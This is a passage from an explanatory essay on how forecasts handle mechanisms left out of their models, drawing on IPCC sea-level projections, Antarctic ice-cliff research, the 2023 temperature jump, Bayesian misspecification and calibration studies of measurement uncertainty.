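| Left out of the total: ice flow that speeds up with warming | −0.01 to 0.17 |

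The range for total sea-level rise is narrower than the sum of the ranges for its parts because the errors are largely independent. The total also includes about 3.5 centimeters for the faster ice flow measured in 1993–2003, assuming the flow stayed at that level for the rest of the century. The IPCC also tried two other assumptions. The total fell by 2 centimeters if the acceleration died away, and its upper end rose by 10 to 20 centimeters if the acceleration grew in step with global temperature. The IPCC stressed that it couldn't assess the likelihood of any of the three assumptions, and warned in its summary that larger values were possible.

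Stefan Rahmstorf, an ocean physicist who attended the final negotiations with the German delegation, wrote on the blog RealClimate (2007) that many articles treated the IPCC's new sea-level projection as good news. Some reported that the IPCC had cut its worst case from 88 centimeters, the top of the range in its 2001 report, to 59 or even 43. But the 88 included 18 centimeters for uncertainty about land ice, including a rough allowance for changing ice flow in Greenland. On a like-for-like basis, the expected rise had hardly changed.

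Between the two reports, scientists became less sure about the ice sheets. According to Rahmstorf, the IPCC therefore took the uncertainty about ice flow out of the range and discussed it in the text instead. More doubt about the process led to a lower published upper limit. That discussion was accurate and easy to find, but a reader who compared only the numbers would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

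Rahmstorf also thought the IPCC should have left ice flow out. For the highest emissions, the best estimate was that the ice sheets would gain enough snow to lower the sea by 3 centimeters, while the constant-flow assumption added 3 centimeters back. The forecast therefore included no net contribution from the two largest bodies of ice on Earth, partly because of a guess that Rahmstorf considered baseless. The German delegation proposed removing the assumption from the table so that readers could see what the range included and what it left out. The proposal got no support. One objection from the IPCC authors was that they couldn't recalculate the numbers quickly.

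Another sign that the models were missing something was that they gave an average sea level rise of 1.2 millimeters a year for 1961–2003, while the measured rise was 1.8. The detailed chapter acknowledged that estimates of the contributions based on observations also added up to less than the measured rise, and that this might mean the projections were too low. Rahmstorf tried and failed to get the models' shortfall mentioned in the summary. A gap like this doesn't identify the missing process, or even show that there is one, since errors in the old measurements could also produce it.

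Faster flow did turn out to be important. PBS News' *Earth lost more than 12 trillion tons of ice* (2026) puts the combined ice loss from Greenland and Antarctica since 1979 at 12.5 trillion tons. Most of it came from glaciers flowing faster into the ocean, not from surface melting, according to the study described in Bassi's *Greenland and Antarctica Have Lost More Than 12 Trillion Tons of Ice* (2026).

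A projection that omits a process can still be accurate in the near term. The IPCC's next assessment, in 2013, included an estimate for rapid ice flow but not for a runaway collapse. *Evolution of 21st century sea-level projections* compares that assessment's projections with measurements from 2007 onward and finds close agreement. This agreement is weak evidence about the upper end of the range for 2100, because an instability that starts in the 2050s would not show up in data from the 2010s.

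### Ice cliffs and the opposite error

DeConto and Pollard (2016) simulated some of the missing processes, namely the breakup of ice shelves and the collapse of the cliffs left behind. They found that Antarctica alone could raise sea level by more than a meter by 2100, and by more than 15 meters by 2500, if emissions continued unabated. Their university announced the study under the headline *Sea-level rise could nearly double over earlier estimates in next 100 years* (2016).

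The model used a simple rule in which ice cliffs began to fail at 80 meters above the water, and those 100 meters or higher retreated by 10 meters a day. DeConto and Pollard took these values from a few observations of two glaciers, one in Greenland and one on the Antarctic Peninsula. They then calibrated the model against estimates of sea level in past warm periods. Carbon Brief's *The critical role of ‘grounding zones’* (2024) puts sea level in the Pliocene, about 3 to 5 million years ago, at 6 to 40 meters above today's, and almost no ice-sheet model reaches even the lower figure. This gap is good evidence that ordinary models lack something, but much weaker evidence that they lack cliff collapse in particular, because any process that makes ice more sensitive to warming would help to close it.

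DeConto, Pollard and other colleagues later lowered the figure for 2100 from about a meter to about 0.35 meters, with the same high emissions. Until 2024, every sea-level projection that included cliff collapse came from their model. In *The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable*, Morlighem, Goldberg and colleagues (2024) tested cliff collapse on Thwaites Glacier with three other models. They used a newer rule, which other researchers had derived from a detailed simulation of how ice deforms and breaks. Under this rule, cliffs up to 135 meters tall remain standing. Cliffs just above that height retreat by about a meter a day, and the rate rises steeply with height, with no upper limit.

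Whether the front of a glacier retreats depends on two speeds:

retreat = rate at which the cliff breaks back − speed at which the glacier flows forward

In the first experiment, Morlighem and colleagues removed all the floating ice at once, which exposes taller cliffs than a gradual breakup would. Cliffs exceeded 135 meters in only a few places, and there collapse removed at most 6 or 7 meters of ice a day. Without its shelf, the glacier flowed up to 8 meters a day (3 kilometers a year) faster, and this increase alone was enough to offset the collapse. The ice also stretched and thinned by more than 100 meters a year near the front, which lowered the cliffs. In all three models, the front stayed close to its starting position for a century.

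In the second experiment, they made the grounding line retreat a kilometer a year for 50 years, into a basin more than 1,000 meters deep, and then removed the ice shelf. Much more of the front now exceeded 135 meters. The front retreated slightly for a couple of years and then stopped. Further runs showed that the cliffs would have to crumble 25 times faster to start an unstoppable retreat.

Morlighem and colleagues chose the worst case for most settings, but the cliff rule they used may be too mild. Its developers called it conservative, and it allows no collapse below 135 meters. *The potential of Marine Ice Cliff Instability for Amundsen Sea glaciers revisited* (Sun and Gudmundsson, 2026) avoids this objection by using DeConto and Pollard's own rule in a high-resolution model. Tall fronts on fast-flowing glaciers retreated at first, but soon recovered as the ice deformed and the cliffs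 became lower. The rule also failed where it could be checked. It made ice retreat in slow-flowing areas that already have cliffs above 80 meters, but no such retreat is happening there.

Measurements of real cliffs are less reassuring, because they suggest that both rules underestimate how fast cliffs collapse. In *Empirical constraints on ice-cliff calving*, Needell, Walker and Bassis (2025) compiled 15,015 observations of cliff height around Antarctica and Greenland and found only 16 glaciers with cliffs above 90 meters. For four of these, satellites passed often enough during a retreat to measure its speed. Cliffs about 100 meters high retreated at more than three times the rate given by DeConto and Pollard's rule. The newer rule matched the observed rates only for cliffs nearly twice as high.

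Yet none of the glaciers went into runaway retreat. The ice thinned as it stretched, and the ice behind the tallest cliffs wasn't much thicker than the ice that had fallen. Needell says in *Satellite data reveal how Antarctica's ice cliffs behave over time* (Chu 2026) that all the glaciers eventually stabilized. That article covers the version of the study that *Science* published in October 2026.

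The survey covered only four glaciers, and Thwaites wasn't one of them. Its tallest cliff was 128 meters, whereas some researchers have suggested that retreat at Thwaites could expose cliffs of more than 200. Needell and colleagues see no reason why tall cliffs couldn't form elsewhere in front of ice that thickens steeply inland. The case for a runaway this century is still much weaker than it was in 2016, because both models and measurements indicate that ice flows faster and thins when it loses its support, which slows the collapse. New findings can also lead scientists away from the truth, which some researchers call negative learning. Cliff collapse does happen, but the model got its size wrong and left out much of what stops it, so a forecaster who had simply added the extra meter to the range in 2016 would probably have overstated the danger.

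### The high-impact storyline of 2021

The IPCC (2021) projected a "likely" sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 meters between 1995–2014 and 2100 in a very-high-emissions scenario, with a central estimate of 0.77, and 0.32 to 0.62 meters in a low-emissions scenario. Both ranges cover only processes that the IPCC could project with at least medium confidence. "Likely" in IPCC reports means a probability of at least 66%, so even if the IPCC was right about those processes, the true figure could have as much as a one-in-three chance of falling outside the range.

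The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report put the other ice-sheet processes into a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline", which describes how events might unfold and combine without giving a precise probability. In this storyline, ice shelves disintegrate earlier than projected, marine ice-sheet and ice-cliff instabilities set in widely around Antarctica, and Greenland loses ice faster than expected. With high emissions, these processes together could add more than a meter to sea-level rise by 2100. As RealClimate (2021) pointed out, the uncertainty is only toward a higher rise. The report's main sea-level graph shows the wider possibilities as separate, fainter bands, which draw on cliff-collapse modeling and structured expert judgment.

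This arrangement proved useful when the evidence about cliffs changed. Researchers who worked on the 2024 modeling wrote in Scientific American that their results called the IPCC's worst case into question. The main range didn't need revising because it had never included cliff collapse. But the storyline combines several processes in a single figure, so a reader can't tell how much of the extra meter to subtract for cliff collapse. It may not be much, since a high-end estimate that van de Wal and colleagues (2022) produced for coastal planners emphasizes the timing of ice-shelf collapse more than the instabilities and still reaches 1.6 meters in 2100.

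Both the range and the storyline also left out melting caused by seawater flowing under the ice past the grounding line. Modelers had usually treated that line as a sharp boundary with little melting behind it. But satellites that pass over Thwaites several times a day have shown the ice lifting with the tide, which lets warm seawater run up to 6 kilometers underneath. Carbon Brief noted in 2024 that the projections behind the IPCC's reports didn't include this melting.

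UC Irvine (2026) announced a model of Thwaites Glacier that includes a zone of seawater intrusion 4 to 6 kilometers wide. This doubled the glacier's projected contribution to sea level by 2100, to as much as 30 millimeters, even without further warming. The model also reproduced changes since the 1990s that were four times as pronounced as in traditional models. Eric Rignot, one of its developers, blamed "missing physics" for the earlier mismatch with observations. However, the team calibrated the model against the same record, which makes the match weaker evidence that the model is right. The mechanism behind DeConto and Pollard's projections attracted most of the attention. It may not be the one that matters most, but seawater intrusion has so far added only about 15 millimeters to the projection for this one glacier, compared with the meter that DeConto and Pollard first projected for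 Antarctica.

### The record heat of 2023

In 2023 the global temperature broke the previous record by a wide margin, a surprise to climate scientists that developed within months. In March 2024 Gavin Schmidt, the director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, wrote in *Nature* that about 0.2°C of the heat remained unexplained after allowing for every plausible cause. He raised the possibility that warming was already changing how the climate system works, which would have meant that the models lacked something important.

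One cause was El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that raises global temperatures for a year or so. Another was a 2020 rule that cut the sulfur in ship fuel, which reduced the particles that make clouds brighter. The sun was also near the peak of its cycle. In January 2022, the undersea volcano Hunga Tonga had put a huge amount of water vapor into the stratosphere. Water vapor traps heat, but the eruption also produced cooling particles, and Schoeberl and colleagues (2024) calculated that its net effect over the next two years was a slight cooling.

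Goessling, Rackow and Jung (2024) found that the Earth reflected unusually little sunlight in 2023, largely because there were fewer low clouds. They estimated that the year would have been about 0.23°C cooler without the drop in reflected sunlight since late 2020. This is about the size of the unexplained part of that year's warmth, but it doesn't explain why low clouds had declined. Cleaner air, natural variation and a response of clouds to warming could all have contributed.

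Other researchers asked how often existing models produce such a jump without any new process. Raghuraman and colleagues (2024) searched long simulations and found jumps as large as the one from 2022 to 2023 in only 1.6% of years. But the real jump followed a long La Niña, the cool counterpart of El Niño, and in simulations with that sequence the share rose to 10.3%. Terhaar and colleagues (2025) found that models could also produce the jump in sea surface temperature, though only about once in 500 years given the warming trend.

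Some of the inputs were also out of date. The standard simulations use measured emissions only up to 2014 and scenarios after that, and East Asia cut its sulfur pollution faster than many scenarios assumed. Samset and colleagues (2025) estimated that this cleanup added about 0.07°C to global temperature since around 2010. Such an error affects the trend over a decade more than the jump in a single year.

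The best explanation for the 2023 jump is therefore natural variation on top of long-term warming, with some contribution from wrong model inputs. The role of clouds is the least certain part of this explanation. Even if clouds turn out to respond to warming more strongly than expected, climate models already include that response, so they would have represented a process badly rather than left it out. A large residual was only weak evidence of a missing mechanism until somebody had checked the inputs and worked out how often existing models produce residuals of that size, though it was reasonable to suspect one in early 2024.

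### Exclude it, include it or report it separately

The simplest approach is to leave the process out of the projection and add a note saying so, as the IPCC did in 2007. The main range then includes only what the models can support. But people repeat the range without the note, and the range can narrow just when scientists become more worried.

Including the process in the range avoids this. The 2001 report did so in part by making an allowance for land ice, but it left out a West Antarctic collapse as too unlikely. A combined range requires a probability for the process, and the result can depend heavily on that probability. Suppose the 2021 range of 0.63 to 1.01 meters covers the middle two-thirds of a roughly bell-shaped distribution, and that omitted processes might add exactly one meter. If the chance of this is 5%, the top of the combined range rises only to about 1.06 meters, even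 though the chance of more than 1.5 meters has gone from well under 1% to about 5%. If the chance is 20%, the top rises to about 1.6 meters. Nobody has a well-supported figure for the actual probability.

Reporting the process separately seems the best of the three when its effect could be large and its probability is disputed. Someone designing a storm barrier to last a century can plan for the storyline, while the owner of a building with thirty years left can use the main range. Scientists can also revise the storyline or the range without changing the other. But readers may still ignore the storyline or quote it as the forecast, and calling it "low-likelihood" is a judgment about a probability that experts can't agree on. A storyline also has to start from a mechanism that somebody has described, which is why the 2021 storyline included ice cliffs but not seawater under the ice.

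## Can probability theory allow for a mechanism nobody has listed?

Forecasters usually revise probabilities with Bayes' rule. They list hypotheses and give each a *prior* probability. When evidence arrives, they multiply each prior by the *likelihood*, the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true. They then rescale the products to add up to 100%, which gives the *posterior* probabilities. The listed hypotheses therefore share all the probability, however badly they fit the evidence. A hypothesis that isn't on the list has, in effect, a prior of zero. As the philosopher Autzen points out, a probability that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

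### Updating when every hypothesis is false

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) illustrates the problem with a coin. The two listed hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 20% of the time and that it lands heads 80% of the time, start out equally probable. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of the 80% hypothesis by four (0.8/0.2), and each tail divides them by four.

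Suppose the coin is actually fair, and 100 tosses give 55 heads and 45 tails. The ten extra heads make the odds 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, in favor of the 80% hypothesis over the 20% hypothesis. With 45 heads, the same odds would favor the 20% hypothesis. A fair coin gives a result at least this lopsided in about 37% of such trials, so a forecaster could easily become almost certain of one hypothesis when both are equally wrong. The posterior doesn't show that both are wrong. A separate check of the favored hypothesis against the data would, because a coin that lands heads 80% of the time would hardly ever give as few as 55 heads in 100 tosses.

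If the true rate is 60%, the 80% hypothesis is still false but is closer to the truth. Statisticians measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(x) × ln[p(x)/q(x)]

Here p(x) is the true probability of each outcome and q(x) is the probability under the hypothesis. The divergence is about 0.10 for the 80% hypothesis and 0.38 for the 20% hypothesis. Each toss multiplies the odds in favor of the 80% hypothesis, which is closer to the truth, by about 1.3 on average, so more data make the forecaster more confident in a false hypothesis.

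The same thing happens in many models besides coin tosses. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits Berk (1966) with the first study of where posteriors end up when the model is wrong. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) states the general result that, for a fixed list of hypotheses, the posterior concentrates on the one with the smallest divergence from the true distribution as data accumulate, even if none is true. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) covers infinitely large families of hypotheses, so a longer list doesn't help unless it includes the truth or something close to it.

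The closest hypothesis may be good enough for some purposes. But Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, note that the value a wrong model converges to often differs from the quantity economists want to know. The coverage of the intervals around that value can also be arbitrarily far from the stated level, according to *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020).

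Kriegler (2007), in *Updating and Testing Beliefs*, used a simulation to show how leaving the true model off the list affects forecasts. Each number in the simulated series depended on the previous two plus random noise, but the listed models let each number depend only on the previous one. After 5,000 observations, the posterior had settled on a narrow range of models, and the predicted spread of future values was narrower than before any data. The real spread was much wider than either prediction. By the standard formulas for such series, about 24% of the real values lie more than three standard deviations of the noise from the average. Under the model that the posterior settles on, that share is below 1%.

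People may do even worse than Bayes' rule. In the experiments reported in *Weighting Competing Models* (Aina and Schneider, 2026), participants saw data that several models could explain. The most common way of updating was to give full weight to the best-fitting model.

### Negative learning

Small and Fischbeck had already warned of this in 1999, in *False Precision in Bayesian Updating with Incomplete Models*. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and Webster (2008) used DICE, a model that links the world economy to the climate, to simulate how *negative learning* could lead scientists away from the truth.

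The scientists in the simulation are estimating climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Their model lacks a feedback that starts once warming passes 1°C and builds over three decades. The feedback adds 30% of the previous decade's heating effect to the current decade's, which raises the eventual warming from a doubling by about 40%. The scientists update their estimate every decade from 2000 to 2040, using temperatures that include the feedback.

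In the incomplete model, only a higher sensitivity can account for the extra warming. In three of the four cases Oppenheimer and colleagues tried, the estimate therefore narrowed around a value that was too high. Forecasts of future warming were still too low, and the error grew with the length of the forecast. A higher sensitivity can produce about the same warming as the feedback over a few decades, but the two effects grow differently over time.

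Forecasts for the year 2150 became more accurate between 2000 and 2080, partly because 2150 was getting closer. But forecasts made 100 years ahead became less accurate, even though each used more data than the one before. Comparing forecasts made the same number of years ahead is a more informative way to tell whether a model is improving.

In the simulation, if governments choose their emissions cuts with the incomplete model and discover the warming feedback only in 2100, the expected loss is $1.1 trillion in 1995 dollars, compared with knowing about it all along. If the missing feedback instead cools the planet, governments cut emissions too much, but the expected loss is only $10 billion. The direction of the error can therefore matter a great deal. The hundredfold difference is poor evidence about risks in general, though, because it depends on DICE's assumptions about costs and damage,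 and the cooling feedback had a somewhat weaker overall effect.

Real forecasts seem to have gone wrong in similar ways. When births rose during the American baby boom, demographers mistook a temporary increase for a lasting trend and revised their projections in the wrong direction. The 1985 screening of ozone runs also narrowed a forecast based on an incomplete model. In the mid-1970s, even the US Atomic Energy Commission's most conservative outlooks put the country's nuclear capacity in 2000 at more than eight times the actual figure. This case is less clear because the supplement attributes the persistent optimism to politics and institutions, which could have distorted the projections even with a complete model.

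### Adding "something else" to the list

A forecaster can add a *catch-all*, a category such as "any other cause", which makes the list of mechanisms complete by definition. Suppose the forecaster gives two known mechanisms a prior of 45% each and the catch-all 10%. The new evidence has a likelihood of 0.02 under the first mechanism and 0.001 under the second. Before updating, the forecaster also has to decide how likely the evidence would be under an unspecified mechanism.

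| Hypothesis | Prior | Posterior if the catch-all's likelihood is 0.05 | Posterior if it is 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mechanism | 45% | 62% | 90% |
| Second mechanism | 45% | 3% | 5% |
| Something else | 10% | 35% | 5% |

The same evidence can make an unknown mechanism much more probable or half as probable, depending on the likelihood the forecaster assigns to it, and the forecaster has no good reason to prefer one answer. A specific mechanism has a likelihood because it describes how the evidence would arise. "Something else" includes some mechanisms that would make the evidence almost certain and others that would make it almost impossible. If its likelihood could be anything from 0 to 1, its posterior probability could be anything from 0 to 91%.

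The 10% prior is also hard to justify. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) collects objections from philosophers who think there is no principled way to choose it. Wesley Salmon called the probability of the catch-all utterly intractable. He and Abner Shimony proposed leaving the catch-all out and treating probabilities as relative to the hypotheses under investigation. That works for scientists who only want to compare the two known mechanisms, because the first is 20 times as probable as the second whatever probability the catch-all has. But someone deciding whether to evacuate an island needs the total risk, which includes the risk from mechanisms nobody has listed.

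de Canson argues that these philosophers are wrong to reject catch-alls. In this view, people who think of a new possibility are drawing finer distinctions within what they already believed possible. Someone who expects a wrapped book to be a novel or poetry, and then thinks of short stories, has split up the old "something else". This is a good defense of the catch-all as a way to represent beliefs. It doesn't give the forecaster a likelihood, though, and people tend to underestimate how much a list leaves out even when they know the subject.

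### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, approach the problem from the forecast itself. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the chance if its argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

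Suppose an argument puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being unsound, and that if it is, the chance of the catastrophe is one in a thousand. The possibility that the argument is unsound then adds one in a million to the total probability, making it about a thousand times the reported figure.

Unsound arguments are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred medical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as the top ones. An influential safety analysis of a particle collider on Long Island put the chance of producing dangerous "strange matter" below two in a billion per year. The argument had around 30 steps. If each had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one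 mistake would be about 0.3%. After the collider had run for five years, two other researchers found a flaw in the argument. It had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without accounting for the fact that nobody would be alive to observe the Earth's destruction.

The paper wrongly attributes Castle Bravo's unexpected yield to neglected lithium-7, an explanation that Bates and Chadwick's modern calculations contradict. This mistake somewhat supports the paper's point and doesn't affect its formula. Ord and colleagues show that even if there is a 90% chance that their whole approach is wrong and readers should take reported probabilities at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate still rises to about one in ten million.

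The formula is less useful for larger risks. Ord and colleagues say that the correction matters little when the reported probability is moderately high, and might turn 10% into 10.001%. This is right if unsound arguments are rare, but a model of a poorly understood system could easily have a 30% chance of missing something important. Suppose such a model puts the risk at 10%. If the risk is 1% when the model is wrong, the total falls to 7.3%. If it is 40%, the total rises to 19%. The correction is substantial and could be up or down, whereas for a one-in-a-billion estimate almost any correction is upward. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, so many AI forecasts fall in the range where the formula doesn't determine whether to raise or lower the estimate.

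The formula still requires an estimate of P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. Choosing that estimate is much the same problem as choosing a likelihood for the catch-all. But the formula makes the guess visible, so a reader who thinks 1% is too low can change it and see how the result changes.

Ord and colleagues recommend adding independent arguments, since two are less likely to fail together than one is to fail alone. But arguments that are independent in some ways can still share an omission. The nine models in the 1985 ozone assessment all left out the surface reactions, so their agreement was almost no evidence against a missing mechanism, though it was decent evidence against a programming error in any one of them.

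### Counting causes seen only once

When there is a long record of incidents, the probability of a new cause can come from data. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method during their codebreaking work in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is:

number of kinds seen exactly once / total number of observations

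Suppose an industry has recorded 200 incidents, and 30 of them have causes that appear only once. The chance that the next incident has a new cause is then about 30/200, or 15%. This is because if we took one incident out of the record and treated it as the latest, its cause would be missing from the other 199 only if it was one of those 30. The analyst doesn't need to know what the unseen causes are or how many there are.

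At a 15% chance per incident, there is about an 80% chance that at least one of the next ten incidents will have a cause that wasn't in the original record.

The estimate assumes that incidents are independent draws from a fixed mix of causes. If the industry adopts a new technology, the old record shows only how often the old technology produced surprises. If one fault sets off ten incidents, the record contains fewer independent observations than incidents. Investigators may also file an unfamiliar cause under a familiar heading, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate also depends on how finely investigators define a cause. "Pump failure" may appear dozens of times as a single cause, but if every combination of part, maker and fault counts separately, nearly all causes appear once and the estimate approaches 100%.

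The method also does not measure severity, because each incident counts once, whether it spoiled a batch of product or destroyed a town. Suppose an ordinary incident costs $1 million, but one in 30 of those with new causes costs $1 billion. Incidents with new causes would make up 15% of all incidents but about 86% of the expected cost. There would still be about a 36% chance that the 30 one-off incidents already on record included no billion-dollar disaster, so the analysts might not see that incidents with new causes are costlier on average.

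The Good–Turing estimate is therefore most useful for frequent, well-recorded failures in a system that changes slowly. It would have been little help to the ozone modelers, who had one atmosphere and no record of earlier ozone holes.

### When somebody thinks of a new possibility

Bayes' rule updates probabilities over a fixed list of hypotheses, so it doesn't cover adding a new one. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this, called *Reverse Bayesianism*. Under their rule, a new hypothesis lowers the probabilities of the old ones but leaves the ratios between them unchanged.

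Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, describe someone wondering which film a cinema will show. The person thinks a German film is twice as likely as a French one and has considered only thrillers and comedies. Then it occurs to them that the film could be a drama. Under Reverse Bayesianism, they should still think a German film is twice as likely as a French one.

This seems reasonable if the genre is unrelated to the language. But suppose the person gives drama a 30% chance and remembers that this cinema's dramas are always French. The chance of a German film then falls from 67% to 47%, and the chance of a French one rises from 33% to 53%. A defender of the rule could reply that German is still twice as likely as French if the film isn't a drama. Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule works under its advocates' assumptions, but deny that rationality requires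 it in general. They argue that a new possibility can change how people understand the old ones, and that when it does, no clear line separates the beliefs that should change from those that should stay fixed.

The ozone hole fits their view fairly well. Before 1985, forecasters had good reason to expect the heaviest ozone losses near 40 kilometers rather than near 18. Anyone who had thought of the full cloud mechanism should have changed those odds a lot, even before seeing new measurements, because keeping the old ratio would have preserved the mistake.

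For a forecaster, Reverse Bayesianism has a more basic limitation. It applies only after somebody has thought of the new possibility, and it doesn't determine how much probability to give it. Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) considers the earlier stage, when people suspect that their list is incomplete. Each new possibility comes as a surprise, but people do seem to learn which situations are likely to produce such surprises. A doctor facing the first cases of an unfamiliar disease has more reason to expect one than a doctor treating a mild cold.

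### Ranges instead of single probabilities

Forecasters who can't justify one number can give an *imprecise probability*, which is a range of probabilities or a set of probability distributions. In the catch-all example, a forecaster who accepts any likelihood between 0.005 and 0.05 would report a posterior of 5 to 35%. One who accepts any likelihood from 0 to 1 would report 0 to 91%. The wider range requires fewer assumptions but is nearly useless for making a decision.

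Kriegler used imprecise probabilities to repair Bayes' rule for the simulated series. The listed models received 95% of the prior, and the remaining 5% went to all unknown models as a single group. The new rule also compares the listed models with the data, and it gives the unknown models more weight if the best listed model's errors are too large to be plausibly explained by random noise.

In the case where ordinary updating had failed badly, that weight was about 9% after 40 observations, 47% after 60 and 100% after 80. For series that the listed models could describe well, it quickly fell to zero. The method detected the failure early and gave no false alarm when the models were adequate. But once the weight reaches 100%, the method makes no useful prediction. Kriegler treats this as a signal to look for new models, which is probably right.

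Real models seldom match reality so closely that only noise is left over, and Kriegler worried that the test might reject all of them. The test can also miss a failure, because it detects one only when data contradict the listed models. The 1985 screening kept only ozone runs that agreed with the chosen measurements, so a test on the same measurements would probably not have detected a failure. A risk model would also pass the test if its missing mechanism had not yet affected any data.

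### Can forecasters judge the risk of surprise?

Johnston and colleagues wrote in 1985 that uncertainty from unknown factors could not be quantified, and the trouble with catch-alls supports their claim. There is also a practical reason to leave such numbers out, which is that readers may trust a guess as much as the measured quantities beside it in a table.

Parker and Risbey (2015), in *False Precision, Surprise and Improved Uncertainty Assessment*, disagree with part of this view. They accept that nobody can describe an unknown factor in advance, but they deny that this prevents a reasonable judgment about whether one is likely to matter. They list five conditions that raise the risk:

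- The system is complex, with many interacting parts.
- Knowledge of it is limited.
- The forecasters are overconfident.
- The system has surprised researchers before.
- Conditions are changing to ones that nobody has studied.

Most items on this list applied to ozone forecasting in 1985. Observations of the polar stratosphere were sparse, chlorine was rising to unprecedented levels, and earlier models had already turned out to lack important reactions. A forecaster using the list could have concluded that the published range was too narrow without knowing that clouds played a role.

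This is weaker support than it looks, because the same conditions apply to many forecasts that turn out well. Climate models also describe a complex system under new conditions, yet their sea-level projections have matched measurements closely since 2007. Parker and Risbey offer the conditions as reasonable judgments, and one famous failure isn't enough to estimate how often a warning based on them would be false. The conditions might also show that a surprise is more likely in one field than another, but not whether the chance is 5% or 50%.

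Parker and Risbey think forecasters will rarely if ever have grounds for a precise probability of surprise, and should instead make the whole forecast less precise. A forecaster who would otherwise report a full probability distribution might give a rough range of probabilities, or just a range of plausible outcomes. This can affect decisions. Suppose an official will adopt a policy only if the probability of some outcome is above 65%. A forecast of 70% seems to meet that condition, but a forecast of 60 to 80% leaves it uncertain whether the condition is met.

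The IPCC did something like this in its 2007 projections of global temperature. Modeling studies had given ranges that were supposed to contain the truth 90% of the time. The IPCC published ranges that were wider than many of these and described them only as "likely" (at least 66% probability). Parker and Risbey approve of such adjustments but complain that the IPCC often didn't make clear whether they allowed for unknown mechanisms or only for known ones that the studies had not explored enough.

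In *Never expect the expectation* (2018), the statistician Leonard Smith argues that a probability which assumes a perfect model is irrelevant to real decisions unless it comes with a quantitative account of the model's imperfection. According to Parker and Risbey, Smith suggests publishing a "probability of a big surprise" beside the forecast, which is the chance that the outcome falls well outside the model's range. This is still a judgment, but it avoids some of the catch-all's problems. Forecasters don't have to guess how an unknown mechanism would affect each piece of evidence, and they can eventually use outcomes to check whether the stated chances were reasonable. Weather forecasters can check theirs against thousands of past forecasts, but people who forecast unprecedented events have no such record, so they would have to borrow an error rate from other fields and argue that it applies.

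## Do wider uncertainty intervals solve the problem?

Widening uncertainty intervals helps with some forecasts, but it is a poor remedy for a missing mechanism. Researchers have checked old measurements and forecasts and found that the truth fell outside the stated range far more often than it should have. Their studies give forecasters several error rates to borrow. An obvious response is to multiply the width of an interval by an *inflation factor* to allow for errors the model doesn't represent.

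### How often the truth falls outside the range

Physicists keep remeasuring the constants of nature, such as the speed of light. Newer results are usually more precise, so physicists can check older ones against them. The check uses the standard deviation, a measure of how widely results scatter. If errors follow a bell curve (the *normal distribution*), about 68% of results fall within one standard deviation of the true value, and 95% within 1.96.

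In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (2002, first published in 1986), Henrion and Fischhoff counted how often a new measurement of a physical constant lay more than 2.3 of the old standard deviations from the old value, which should happen 2% of the time. According to Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, it happened about 10 to 40% of the time. If the errors still followed a bell curve, the old intervals should have been between 1.4 and 2.7 times as wide.

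Some of these errors came from a wrong input. Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge was off by three standard deviations because he used a faulty value for the viscosity of air. Others remain unexplained. Six pre-1973 measurements of one quantity in particle physics agreed reasonably well, but later, more accurate measurements differ from the average of those six by about seven standard deviations.

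*An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis* (Shlyakhter, 1994) reports a similar check on 340 pairs of old and new measurements from particle and nuclear physics. Each new measurement had to be at least four times as precise as the old one, so that it could stand in for the true value. Between 15 and 30% of the old values missed by more than two standard deviations, compared with the 5% that a normal distribution predicts. About 5% missed by more than four, roughly 700 times the predicted share. Repeated measurements of uranium in the soil around a former uranium plant in Ohio showed much the same pattern.

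Forecasts did worse. Shlyakhter also examined the United Nations' 1973 population projections for 1985 and the US government's energy projections for 1990. Each projection came with a low and a high figure, and Shlyakhter assumed the range between them was meant to contain the true value 68% of the time. Even on that lenient assumption, the curve that best fits the errors puts almost half of them beyond two standard deviations. The energy projections made in 1987 were somewhat more accurate than those made in 1983, but their ranges were also narrower, so the true values fell outside them about as often.

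The largest of these studies is by Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, who collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. Bailey paired each measurement with every other measurement of the same quantity and expressed the difference in units of their combined uncertainty:

z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two results, and u₁ and u₂ are their stated standard deviations. The inflation factors in the table are the widths that contain 95% of the pairs, divided by 1.96.

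| Field | z above 2 | z above 5 | Width containing 95% of pairs | Inflation factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Fundamental constants | 22% | 7.8% | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% | 9.0 | 4.6 |
| Normal distribution, for reference | 4.6% | 0.00006% | 1.96 | 1.0 |

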